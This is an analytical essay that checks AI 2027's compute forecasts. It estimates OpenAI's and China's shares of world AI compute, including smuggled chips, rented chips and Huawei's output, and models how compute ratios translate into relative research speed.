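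OpenAI's share depends just as much on the world total. If that total is 100 million H100e, Dean's figure, 14 to 20 million H100e would give OpenAI 14% to 20%. If new compute keeps growing at 2.5x, the total will be closer to 135 million, and the same chips would give OpenAI only 10% to 15%. OpenAI could therefore meet the forecast for power, and even the forecast for the number of H100e, but still miss the forecast for its share.

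Projecting from past growth gives a somewhat higher result. Epoch AI considers a case in which the top developers quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, so the developers' share grows by a third each year. At that rate, OpenAI's share of compute sold would rise from 8.7% to about 15% by the end of 2027, and its share of compute in operation would rise from 10.9% to 19%.

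This can't continue for long. In the same example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20%, double it in two and a half years and have about 80% after five. As they approach 100%, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. For their compute to keep quadrupling after that, chip buyers would have to more than double their spending every year, even as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth, since spending is already near 1% of the world's economic output.

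The limit probably won't constrain OpenAI before the end of 2027, because Dean's five developers would still leave more than a third of the world's compute to everyone else. But his increase from 5% to 20% can't simply be extended into later years, when a developer will gain share mainly by taking chips from other large developers.

Some compute is already moving from one AI developer to another. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of its Colossus 1 data center, which has about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Until then, both had served SpaceX's own AI developer. Rental prices for AI chips have also risen by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause.

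According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom and two investment firms plan to provide more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, although much of this may arrive too late to affect 2027. If Anthropic catches up with OpenAI, the two would together need 40% of the world's compute for each to have 20%, compared with the 31% that Dean gave them.

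## Does China have the share that the supplement gave it?

China used roughly 13–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, if the estimates of smuggled chips and rented foreign chips are about right. That agrees with Dean, who has China's usage share going from 14% at the end of 2024 to 13% at the end of 2027. But China's share was probably falling in 2026, and its companies were still building separate data centers. For a single Chinese AGI project to have 12% of the world's compute by the end of 2027, China would probably have to import millions of advanced chips and start pooling the ones it has.

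### What Chinese companies own

Dean gives China's four big owners 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2024 and 8% at the end of 2027. But Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies owned, and that their share had fallen over time.

Epoch AI counts every buyer based in mainland China, so the share of Dean's four companies must be even smaller than Epoch AI's figure for China. But Epoch AI counts only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and it leaves out smuggled ones. If the four companies own many smuggled chips, Dean's figure is more accurate than this comparison suggests.

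*Europe 2031* gives China a share of about 11% from the same data because it measures compute in gigawatts of power. Chinese chips need more power for the same work, so China's share is larger in gigawatts (11.5%) than in H100e (about 5%). The two percentages imply that Chinese-owned compute uses about 2.5 times as much power per H100e as everyone else's. Dean's shares are in H100e, so the figure to compare with his is 5%, and the 11% figure doesn't confirm them.

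### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates the total both from chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and from chips reaching buyers in China, since every smuggled chip has to do both.

To estimate how many chips left the supply chain, they add up cases from indictments and news investigations. The cases come to about 282,000 H100e, and two of them make up nine-tenths of that:

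- **Supermicro:** US prosecutors accuse employees of this server maker of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e, through a front company.
- **Megaspeed:** According to Bloomberg, this Singaporean cloud provider imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100e.

These are allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth of servers as reaching China. The researchers therefore discount the cases, then divide by the fraction of smuggling they think is detected. Their central guess is 25%, partly because investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. This gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100e. With the same discounted evidence, a detection rate of 10% would give about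 1.3 million and a rate of 80% about 170,000, so the estimate depends more on this guess than on any single case.

To estimate from the buyers' end, the researchers multiply the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. They assume 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. They allow for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States had banned exports of Nvidia's H20 and one Chinese seller reportedly sold almost $400 million in chips. They also add about a fifth for chips that companies smuggle in without going through a reseller, which brings the estimate to 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. They average random draws from the two estimates to get the overall figure of 660,000.

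Trade records offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. This is well below 660,000, but the estimate covers only one route and only shipments that Chinese customs recorded.

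Two earlier estimates are lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, added an estimate for 2025 in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Total through 2025 (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
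|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 | – | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | CNAS's figure | 216,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3M |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6M |

(CNAS's 90% range for 2024 is 20,000 to 800,000 chips.)

Epoch AI estimates about 25% more smuggled chips than ChinaTalk but almost 50% more H100e, because it assumes that smugglers brought in newer models. It assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The Financial Times found that Blackwell chips were the most sought after and the most widely available on the Chinese market, which supports this assumption.

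The three estimates agree partly because they share a method. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used CNAS's way of counting sellers. The estimates are also sensitive to new cases. When the Supermicro indictment came out, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

### Chips in China and chips rented abroad

If 660,000 H100e is "roughly a third of China's total compute", as Epoch AI puts it, the total is about 2 million. Adding up the parts gives nearly the same answer:

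- Chips that Chinese companies acquired legally from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei: just over 5% of 20 million, or about 1.1 million H100e
- Smuggled chips: 0.66 million
- Chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei, which ChinaTalk counts individually: 0.2 million

The world had about 20 million H100e at the time, so China had 10% of them. The smuggled chips are already in the world total, because Nvidia sold them to someone. At the low and high ends of the smuggling range, China's share would be about 8% and 15%.

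Dean forecast a world stock of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, and 12% of that is 2.2 million. China's 2 million is therefore only about 7% short of that in absolute terms. But it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and Dean's usage share includes them. ChinaTalk estimates all four sources of Chinese compute:

| Source | Compute (H100e) | 90% range | Share of 20M |
|---|---|---|---|
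| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 2.3% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3M | 2.3% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1M | 4.5% |
| Rented abroad | 1.03M | 600,000–1.8M | 5.1% |
| Total | 2.8M | 1.8M–4.8M | 14% |

The figure for rented chips is the least certain. ChinaTalk added up the data centers that Chinese companies have built or rented, then multiplied the total to allow for unreported ones. The largest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle provides to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would answer.

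A different approach, in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100e for the compute that Chinese companies rent. The upper bound assumes that they rent all the cloud compute left after American AI developers have rented theirs. Published reports of actual deals add up to far less, so a figure near the lower bound is more likely, according to the post. Adding 670,000 to the 2 million H100e in China gives 2.7 million, or 13% of the world's compute. With ChinaTalk's 1.03 million instead, the total is 3 million, or 15%.

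ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* also estimates the total from demand, by working out how much compute China needs to train its models and serve their users. It reports that the two approaches converged on 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is encouraging, but the demand estimate also has large gaps. Its largest category for running models is use by Chinese businesses, which the author puts at about 40% of the American level, although AI companies in both countries disclose little about such use.

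Part of China's compute also falls below Dean's performance floor. The H20 has 0.15 H100e, and most chips from the smaller Chinese makers have less than 0.25. Removing all these chips would lower ChinaTalk's total by about 380,000 H100e and China's share by nearly two percentage points. But the H20 has unusually high memory bandwidth and may be better than an H100 at running finished models. Leaving out the H20 is reasonable when estimating how much training China can do, but doing so understates how many AI researchers China could run.

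Chinese companies can rent advanced Nvidia chips in other countries, because US export controls generally allow it. ChinaTalk doubts that they can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating over long distances. One reader objected that distance shouldn't prevent such runs, and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle. The objection seems right, at least for a large cluster such as the one in Johor, because a company could do a whole training run inside it and send back only the finished model.

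### Why other estimates give 10% or 15%

Epoch AI published another estimate in October 2026, based on customs records and domestic production data. It put 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. This supports the estimate of 2 million H100e for the end of 2025, because 10% of 20 million is 2 million. It is also a useful check because it tracks chip shipments instead of starting from the chip revenue of Nvidia and others.

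The customs estimate measures where chips are, regardless of who owns or uses them. A chip in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if ByteDance rents it from an American company. The estimate therefore can't include the overseas compute that raises China's usage share from 10% to 13–15%.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, from April 2025, gives China 15%. That figure is also based on where the hardware is located, but it covers a sample of known supercomputers instead of all AI chips. The researchers searched public information for individual systems and included only those with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. They estimate that they found 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

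China's share of the sample equals its share of the world only if the researchers found the same proportion of Chinese systems as of American ones. They may have missed more of the Chinese ones, since Chinese owners can be secretive. For this reason, Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data on such systems through July 2025, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound. But the sample also misses many of the chips that Google uses internally and says little about, and Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Missing American systems would make China's share look too large.

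The sample also ends in early 2025, before American companies added most of that year's 13 million H100e. China's share could have fallen from 15% to 10% by the end of the year without China losing any chips.

### Huawei's output

To keep 10% of the world's compute, China has to get 10% of the new compute. At the growth rate that Epoch AI has measured since 2024, the world will add about 33 million H100e in 2026, so China will need 3.3 million of them.

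Huawei can't supply nearly that many. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100e. Measured in H100e, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of the estimates. It is less than 3% of all the compute that the world is likely to add.

High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. Epoch AI works out the number of chips from the memory available for each model:

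| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. The 910Cs, at about 0.77 H100e each, provide more than a third of the year's compute, so Huawei has to replace them before its output can grow. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China makes for it, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

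Half of the chips are also a poor fit for research. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for processing a user's request before a model starts its answer, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth. The chip has half the bandwidth of the older 910C. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* also describes the 950PR as primarily a chip for running models. It describes the 950DT, which Huawei expects to release in the last quarter of 2026, as the one for training.

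Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that chip quality matters less than this suggests. ChinaTalk reports that he asked why China couldn't just use four or ten times as many chips, since AI work can run on many chips in parallel. Huawei's CloudMatrix already works this way, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes only a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each one does about a seventh as much arithmetic.

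Dean was roughly right about the quality of Chinese chips. He expected them to be about three years behind Nvidia's, and the 950DT has half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. He also expected China to make them in large quantities, but so far it hasn't.

### How the scenario's three sources turned out

Kokotajlo and Lifland expected China to add 1.5 million H100e between mid-2025 and mid-2026, for a total of 3 million. The later estimates suggest that it added about 1.2 million.

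| Source | AI 2027 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 2M chips, 800,000 H100e | 1.15M chips, about 700,000 H100e |
| Smuggling | 60,000 chips, 450,000 H100e | 280,000 chips, 480,000 H100e |
| Legal imports | About 1M chips, 250,000 H100e | Almost none confirmed |

(The later figure for Huawei takes half of its output in 2025 and half of its expected output in 2026. The one for smuggling is Epoch AI's median for the whole of 2025.)

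Huawei made far fewer chips than in the scenario. SemiAnalysis put its shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. But each chip provided more compute than the 0.4 H100e that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed, so Huawei's total compute was only about an eighth lower than they estimated. Their estimate of smuggled compute was also close, though they expected fewer and much more powerful smuggled chips.

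If smuggling continued at the same rate in 2026, China had about 2.7 million H100e within its borders by mid-year, close to the 3 million in the scenario. But the world's stock had probably reached about 33 million by then, so China had 8% of it, compared with 12% in the scenario.

### Legal imports

Legal imports could change this quickly. China had bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, when the United States banned their sale to China. The US government lifted the ban in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, as Epoch AI notes. Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero in 2026.

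The more important chip is now the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 and about seven times that of the H20. In April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export it to China, according to Epoch AI. But ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its total because nobody had confirmed them and regulators might still block them. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that US licensing policy also requires exporters to show that sales to China won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. That could be hard while memory and packaging are scarce.

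The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers what would happen if the United States exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026. They would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. They would also determine whether China keeps its share:

- **Without H200s:** China starts 2026 with 2 million H100e and adds 880,000 from Huawei. If smugglers bring in another 480,000, as in 2025, it ends the year with about 3.4 million, or 6% of a world stock of 53 million.
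- **With 3 million H200s:** It ends the year with 6.4 million, or 12%.

China's usage share would be higher in both cases because Chinese companies also rent chips. Without H200s, it would be about 8% if they kept renting 1 million H100e, and about 11% if they kept renting 5% of the world's compute.

Dean projects that China will be using 13 million H100e at the end of 2027. Without H200s, China would have to add another 7 to 9 million that year, which is eight to ten times Huawei's total output in 2026. Smuggling is unlikely to supply that many, because even the top of Epoch AI's range is 1.6 million over several years. The world's stock may also be closer to 135 million H100e by then than to Dean's 100 million, in which case 13 million would be about 10% of it.

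### Have Chinese developers pooled their chips?

Dean's 12% also requires China to devote 90% of its compute to AGI development, and the scenario puts that compute under one project. Chinese developers had made no visible move toward either by the autumn of 2026, two or three months after the scenario's government begins sending most new chips to the CDZ. A government could allocate chips or rent capacity to a national project without announcing it, so such a plan may still exist. But the known data centers belong to separate companies with their own plans.

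China started with its chips widely scattered. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus Explained*, the country added at least 1 million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000, yet had more capacity than it could use. Many companies and local governments had rushed to buy chips without knowing how to run them, and put them in small data centers that were hard to use or far from customers. Pooling these chips would therefore help, but it would be difficult.

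The government's Eastern Data, Western Compute program moves data centers toward western regions with cheaper electricity, and Inner Mongolia has signed about $27 billion of AI computing projects, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The program is the closest thing to the CDZ in the published reports, but it steers companies toward a region without making them share their chips.

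DeepSeek, for example, is planning its own data center in Inner Mongolia. Bloomberg reported that the site would have a capacity of roughly 1 GW and be partly operational in late 2027 or early 2028. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) says the company plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there, which would make the site one of the largest known clusters of Huawei chips. At half an H100e per chip, 160,000 chips would equal 80,000 H100e, less than 5% of what OpenAI already had at the end of 2025.

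### The largest Chinese developer

Epoch AI's estimates of AI chip use cover only American developers, so any figure for the largest Chinese developer has to start from the national total of 2.8 million H100e. That developer is most likely ByteDance, because of its rented cluster in Malaysia. If the four big Chinese companies split the national total equally, each would have 700,000 H100e. Together they have less than the total, but ByteDance probably has more than a quarter of their combined compute. A plausible range for the largest developer is therefore 500,000 to 900,000 H100e, or 2.5–4.5% of the world's compute.

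That is roughly 30–50% of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e, and similar to what SpaceXAI and Meta's AI lab had. But the figures for the American developers leave out uses such as recommending videos, and ByteDance needs a lot of compute for those. If ByteDance gave 20% of its compute to AGI development, the proportion that Dean estimated for China as a whole in 2024, its frontier researchers would have only 100,000 to 180,000 H100e.

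Chinese AI companies also have much less AI revenue to spend on more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. ByteDance can pay for chips out of its other businesses, but a company that depends on selling AI would need money from investors or the state.

### Horinger and the Centralized Development Zone

Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives an idea of how far China is from having a site like the CDZ. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it had about 81,000 H100e in August 2026, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. The estimate is based on satellite images of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips available at the time.

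| Date | Horinger (H100e) | CDZ in the scenario (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19,000 | – |
| August 2026 | 81,000 | Newly created |
| December 2026 | 104,000 (projected) | – |
| February 2027 | – | 2M |
| August 2027 | – | 5M |
| December 2027 | – | 9M |
| February 2028 | 141,000 (projected) | – |

The CDZ has about 19 times as much compute in February 2027 as Epoch AI projects for Horinger in December 2026. It gets that much because over 80% of China's new chips go there. Horinger is Huawei's own site, yet it added only 62,000 H100e between June 2025 and August 2026, less than a tenth of the roughly 800,000 that Huawei made in that time.

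Building faster would be hard. Workers began clearing the land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025. Epoch AI finds that buildings there have taken about two years on average from the start of the outer shell to full operation. According to one unconfirmed report, the campus will eventually grow to 50 buildings. If each held about 40,000 H100e, like the most recent one, the campus would hold about 2 million H100e, the size of the CDZ in February 2027.

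Compute also costs China much more, as Horinger shows. Epoch AI puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100e, while Dean's forecasts of world spending and production for 2026 work out to $24,000 per H100e, including buildings and power. Horinger's computing equipment also needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, roughly twice as much as OpenAI's did at the end of 2025.

China could still pool its compute by giving one project control of many smaller sites instead of a single giant one. But between a quarter and a third of the compute that Chinese companies use is in other countries. The government couldn't move those chips to a CDZ, and the United States could order American cloud companies to stop renting them out. Without them, even a fully unified Chinese project would have had at most 10% of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

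## How much would different shares change the relative speeds?

With 20% and 12% of the world's compute and equally good AI models, the leading American project would do research roughly 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as the Chinese one. That range comes from a simple rule, which is only an illustration because AI 2027 has no formula for comparing the two sides:

relative research speed = (compute ratio)^*b*

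The exponent *b* measures how strongly research output responds to compute, much like λ in the equation for algorithmic progress. If *b* is 0.5, a project needs four times the compute to be twice as fast.

### Results for four compute ratios

| Comparison | Compute ratio | Relative speed, *b* = 0.3 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American leader (20%) and China (12%), end of 2027 | 1.7 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.67 |
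| OpenBrain (20%) and DeepCent (10%), August 2027 | 2 | 1.23 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Pooled American project (50%) and China (12%) | 4.2 | 1.53 | 2.04 | 4.17 |
| OpenAI and the largest Chinese developer, end of 2025 | about 2.5 | 1.31 | 1.58 | 2.49 |

The last row is the least certain, because it compares OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e with a rough estimate of 700,000 for ByteDance, probably the largest Chinese developer. ByteDance's plausible range is 500,000 to 900,000, which makes the ratio 1.9 to 3.5. If ByteDance used only a fifth of its compute for AGI development, the ratio would be 10 to 17, and with a *b* of 0.5, OpenAI would be three to four times as fast.

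The 50% for a pooled American project may be low, because Dean's AGI-development shares for the five big American developers add up to about 65% at the end of 2027. Pooling them would raise the ratio to 5.4, but with a *b* of 0.5 the relative speed would rise only from 2.0 to 2.3.

If the ratio is 1.7, *b* is 0.5 and both projects start the year level, the American project is 1.29 times as fast as the Chinese one. It therefore needs 12 ÷ 1.29 = 9.3 months to do what the Chinese project does in 12. At the end of the year, the Chinese project is where the American one was 2.7 months earlier. This lead would be 1.7 months if *b* were 0.3 and 4.8 months if *b* were 1.

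This calculation still works if ideas get harder to find or if AIs speed up their own improvement. Let *X* be how far a project has progressed and *C* its compute:

*dX/dt* = *C*^*b* × *f*(*X*)

The function *f* covers both effects and is the same for the two projects. A project with less compute goes through the same stages as its rival, but more slowly.

The calculation assumes that neither side's compute grows. If both sides' compute grows 3.4x a year, as Dean projects for the American leader, the lead after one year is 2.1 months instead of 2.7. At that growth rate, the Chinese project has as much compute as the American one had five months earlier, so over several years its lag would approach five months, whatever the value of *b*. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* similarly ties growth in the length of tasks that AIs can do to the growth of compute, not its level.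 However, the lag could keep growing if AI self-improvement became explosive.

The story in AI 2027 fits a *b* of about 0.6. DeepCent steals Agent-2 in February 2027 and is two months behind OpenBrain in August, so it takes six months to cover what OpenBrain covered in four. That makes OpenBrain 1.5 times as fast, with about twice the compute. This is a rough check, since a spy was helping DeepCent and its chips were harder to use.

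### Where values of *b* could come from

The lowest values of *b* come from asking researchers. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's informal poll of six researchers, the median answer was 60% of current speed with a tenth of the compute, which implies a *b* of 0.22. Their adjusted figure of 40% implies 0.40. The respondents were guessing about a much larger change in compute than the difference between 20% and 12%.

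Another approach uses developers' spending. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a developer spends its research budget as efficiently as possible, each input's share of the budget equals its elasticity, the percentage gain in output from 1% more of that input. If compute's elasticity were higher than its share, the developer could do more research for the same money by hiring fewer people and buying more chips.

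They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of developing a model. If nearly all the rest was compute, *b* would be about 0.67, or less if extra research effort has diminishing returns. But that estimate is from 2024 and includes the cost of training the final model. Developers may also be unable to spend efficiently. A company that would gain more from hiring another good researcher may buy more chips instead because it can't find one.

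Neither approach shows how *b* changes when AIs do most of the research. The change depends on how easily labor can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a developer with plenty of researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by planning its experiments better, but if σ is below 1, the extra researchers mostly wait for chips. Suppose *b* starts at 0.67 and AIs increase research labor 100-fold. In the standard equation with a constant σ and no other diminishing returns, *b* falls to about 0.11 if σ is 2.58 and rises to almost 1 if σ is 0.5.

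Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much compute each company used per employee as wages rose relative to the price of compute. With only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they got two opposite answers:

- **Counting all research compute:** σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Companies bought so much more compute as it got cheaper that it seems to replace labor easily.
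- **Counting experiments near the size of the frontier model:** σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labor can't replace these experiments at all. Frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

The data aren't good enough to determine which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They took that ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive.

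In the second version, more compute also may not mean faster research. If a developer has twice its rival's compute but also uses twice as much to train its models, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than its rival. Its advantage would come from its larger model, and *b* would be close to zero.

The AI Futures Project has since built a quantitative model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In this model, a developer's research effort is the rate at which it completes experiments multiplied by its research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The rate depends on coding labor and experiment compute. The median elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, is about 0.87, so they are slightly hard to substitute for each other.

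Compute also has diminishing returns in the model, with a default exponent of 0.65, so *b* rises toward 0.65 as AIs supply more coding labor. According to the post on the model, further coding automation matters less and less because the project runs short of experiment compute.

This part of the model is very uncertain. The 90% range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labor, with the same experiment compute, is 2 to 201 times. Only some of the model's parameters come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. The model also leaves out the possibility that developers with plenty of AI labor would switch to research that needs less compute, which would lower *b*.

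Most of these estimates put *b* between about 0.2 and 0.7, so 0.5 is a reasonable middle value. A *b* of 1 would fit a project with far more AI researchers than its chips can keep busy. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this kind of compute shortage one of the strongest objections to the idea that AIs could rapidly improve themselves without more hardware.

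### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that both sides have equally good AIs, but a developer with more compute can also train better ones, which raises its multiplier. A fuller rule would multiply the result by the ratio of the two sides' multipliers. In August 2027 of the story, this ratio is 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5, compared with 1.4 from compute if *b* is 0.5. Together they would make OpenBrain 3.5 times as fast as DeepCent. DeepCent's two-month lag implies only 1.5 times, and the scenario text implies 2 times that month. The two factors may overlap, since DeepCent's multiplier of 10 may already reflect its shortage of chips.

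The figures that Cunningham and colleagues use give a rough idea of this effect today. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the score, and each point has recently made AI research about 9% more productive. A developer with twice the training compute would therefore get about 1.5 times as much research done with the same staff and experiments. With a compute ratio of 2 and a *b* of 0.5, its total advantage would be 2.1 instead of 1.4.

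The 9% figure is a rough estimate based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the figure would have to reach about 15% before AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or compute. They think it has been rising, so a small early advantage in compute could matter more later.

Simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model also include the effect of compute on training. In them, a developer with a tenth as much compute for experiments, AI researchers and training takes about six times as long to get from one AI milestone to the next, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. This corresponds to a *b* of 0.78, with a range of 0.54 to 0.90. If the same exponent holds for smaller differences, a compute ratio of 1.7 would make the American project about 1.5 times as fast, rather than 1.3 times.

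Stealing a rival's weights can temporarily close the gap in model quality. After China steals Agent-2, the two sides briefly meet the rule's condition that their models be equally good, but OpenBrain has pulled ahead again by August. China would have to keep stealing new models to stay level.

Under the rule, every H100e is equally useful, but Kokotajlo and Lifland expect China's chips to be harder to use, at least until Agent-2 helps. If the Chinese project got 80% as much useful work from each H100e, its 12% share would be equivalent to 9.6%. The ratio would rise from 1.7 to 2.1 and the relative speed from 1.29 to 1.44.

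The rule uses total compute as a stand-in for experiment compute, but the two sides may devote different shares of their compute to research. In Dean's forecast, the leading American company's experiments use 7% of the world's compute at the end of 2027. A Chinese national project with 12% of the world's compute and few customers to serve could use half of it for experiments, or 6% of the world's compute. The US-to-China ratio of experiment compute would then be only 1.2, and the relative speed 1.08.

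### Which input matters most

Whether China pools its compute affects the relative speeds more than the leader's share or China's total does. The table changes one input at a time and keeps *b* at 0.5.

| Change from Dean's forecast | Compute ratio | Relative speed of the American leader | Lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 1.29 | 2.7 months |
| The leader has 10% of the world's compute, not 20% | 0.8 | 0.91 | China leads by 1 month |
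| China uses 8% of the world's compute, not 13% | 2.8 | 1.67 | 4.8 months |
| China's 12% stays split among four equal developers | 6.7 | 2.58 | 7.4 months |

The 10% is near the low end of what OpenAI's planned power use suggests for 2027. The 8% is roughly what China would use at the end of 2026 without importing Nvidia's H200s. Halving the leader's share changes the ratio by a factor of 2, using the lower Chinese total changes it by a factor of about 1.7, and splitting China's compute among four developers changes it by a factor of 4. The order of these three effects by size is the same for any positive *b*, because the rule raises all three ratios to the same power.

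The split could matter even more if the four developers also used most of their chips for other work. If each used only 20% of its compute for AGI development, it would have less than 1% of the world's compute for this, and the American leader would be more than five times as fast. But separate developers can learn from one another's published research, so China would lose less by staying divided than the rule implies.

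The leader's share still matters because lowering it is the only one of the three changes that puts China ahead. If China pools its compute and the American leader gets only 10%, the Chinese project has more chips. The United States could reverse this by pooling its own compute, which would multiply the leader's share by 2.5 if it started at the scenario's 20%, and by more if it started lower.

The value of *b* also matters more when China is divided. Raising *b* from 0.3 to 1 increases the relative speed from 1.17 to 1.67 if the ratio is 1.7, and from 1.8 to 6.7 if the ratio is 6.7.
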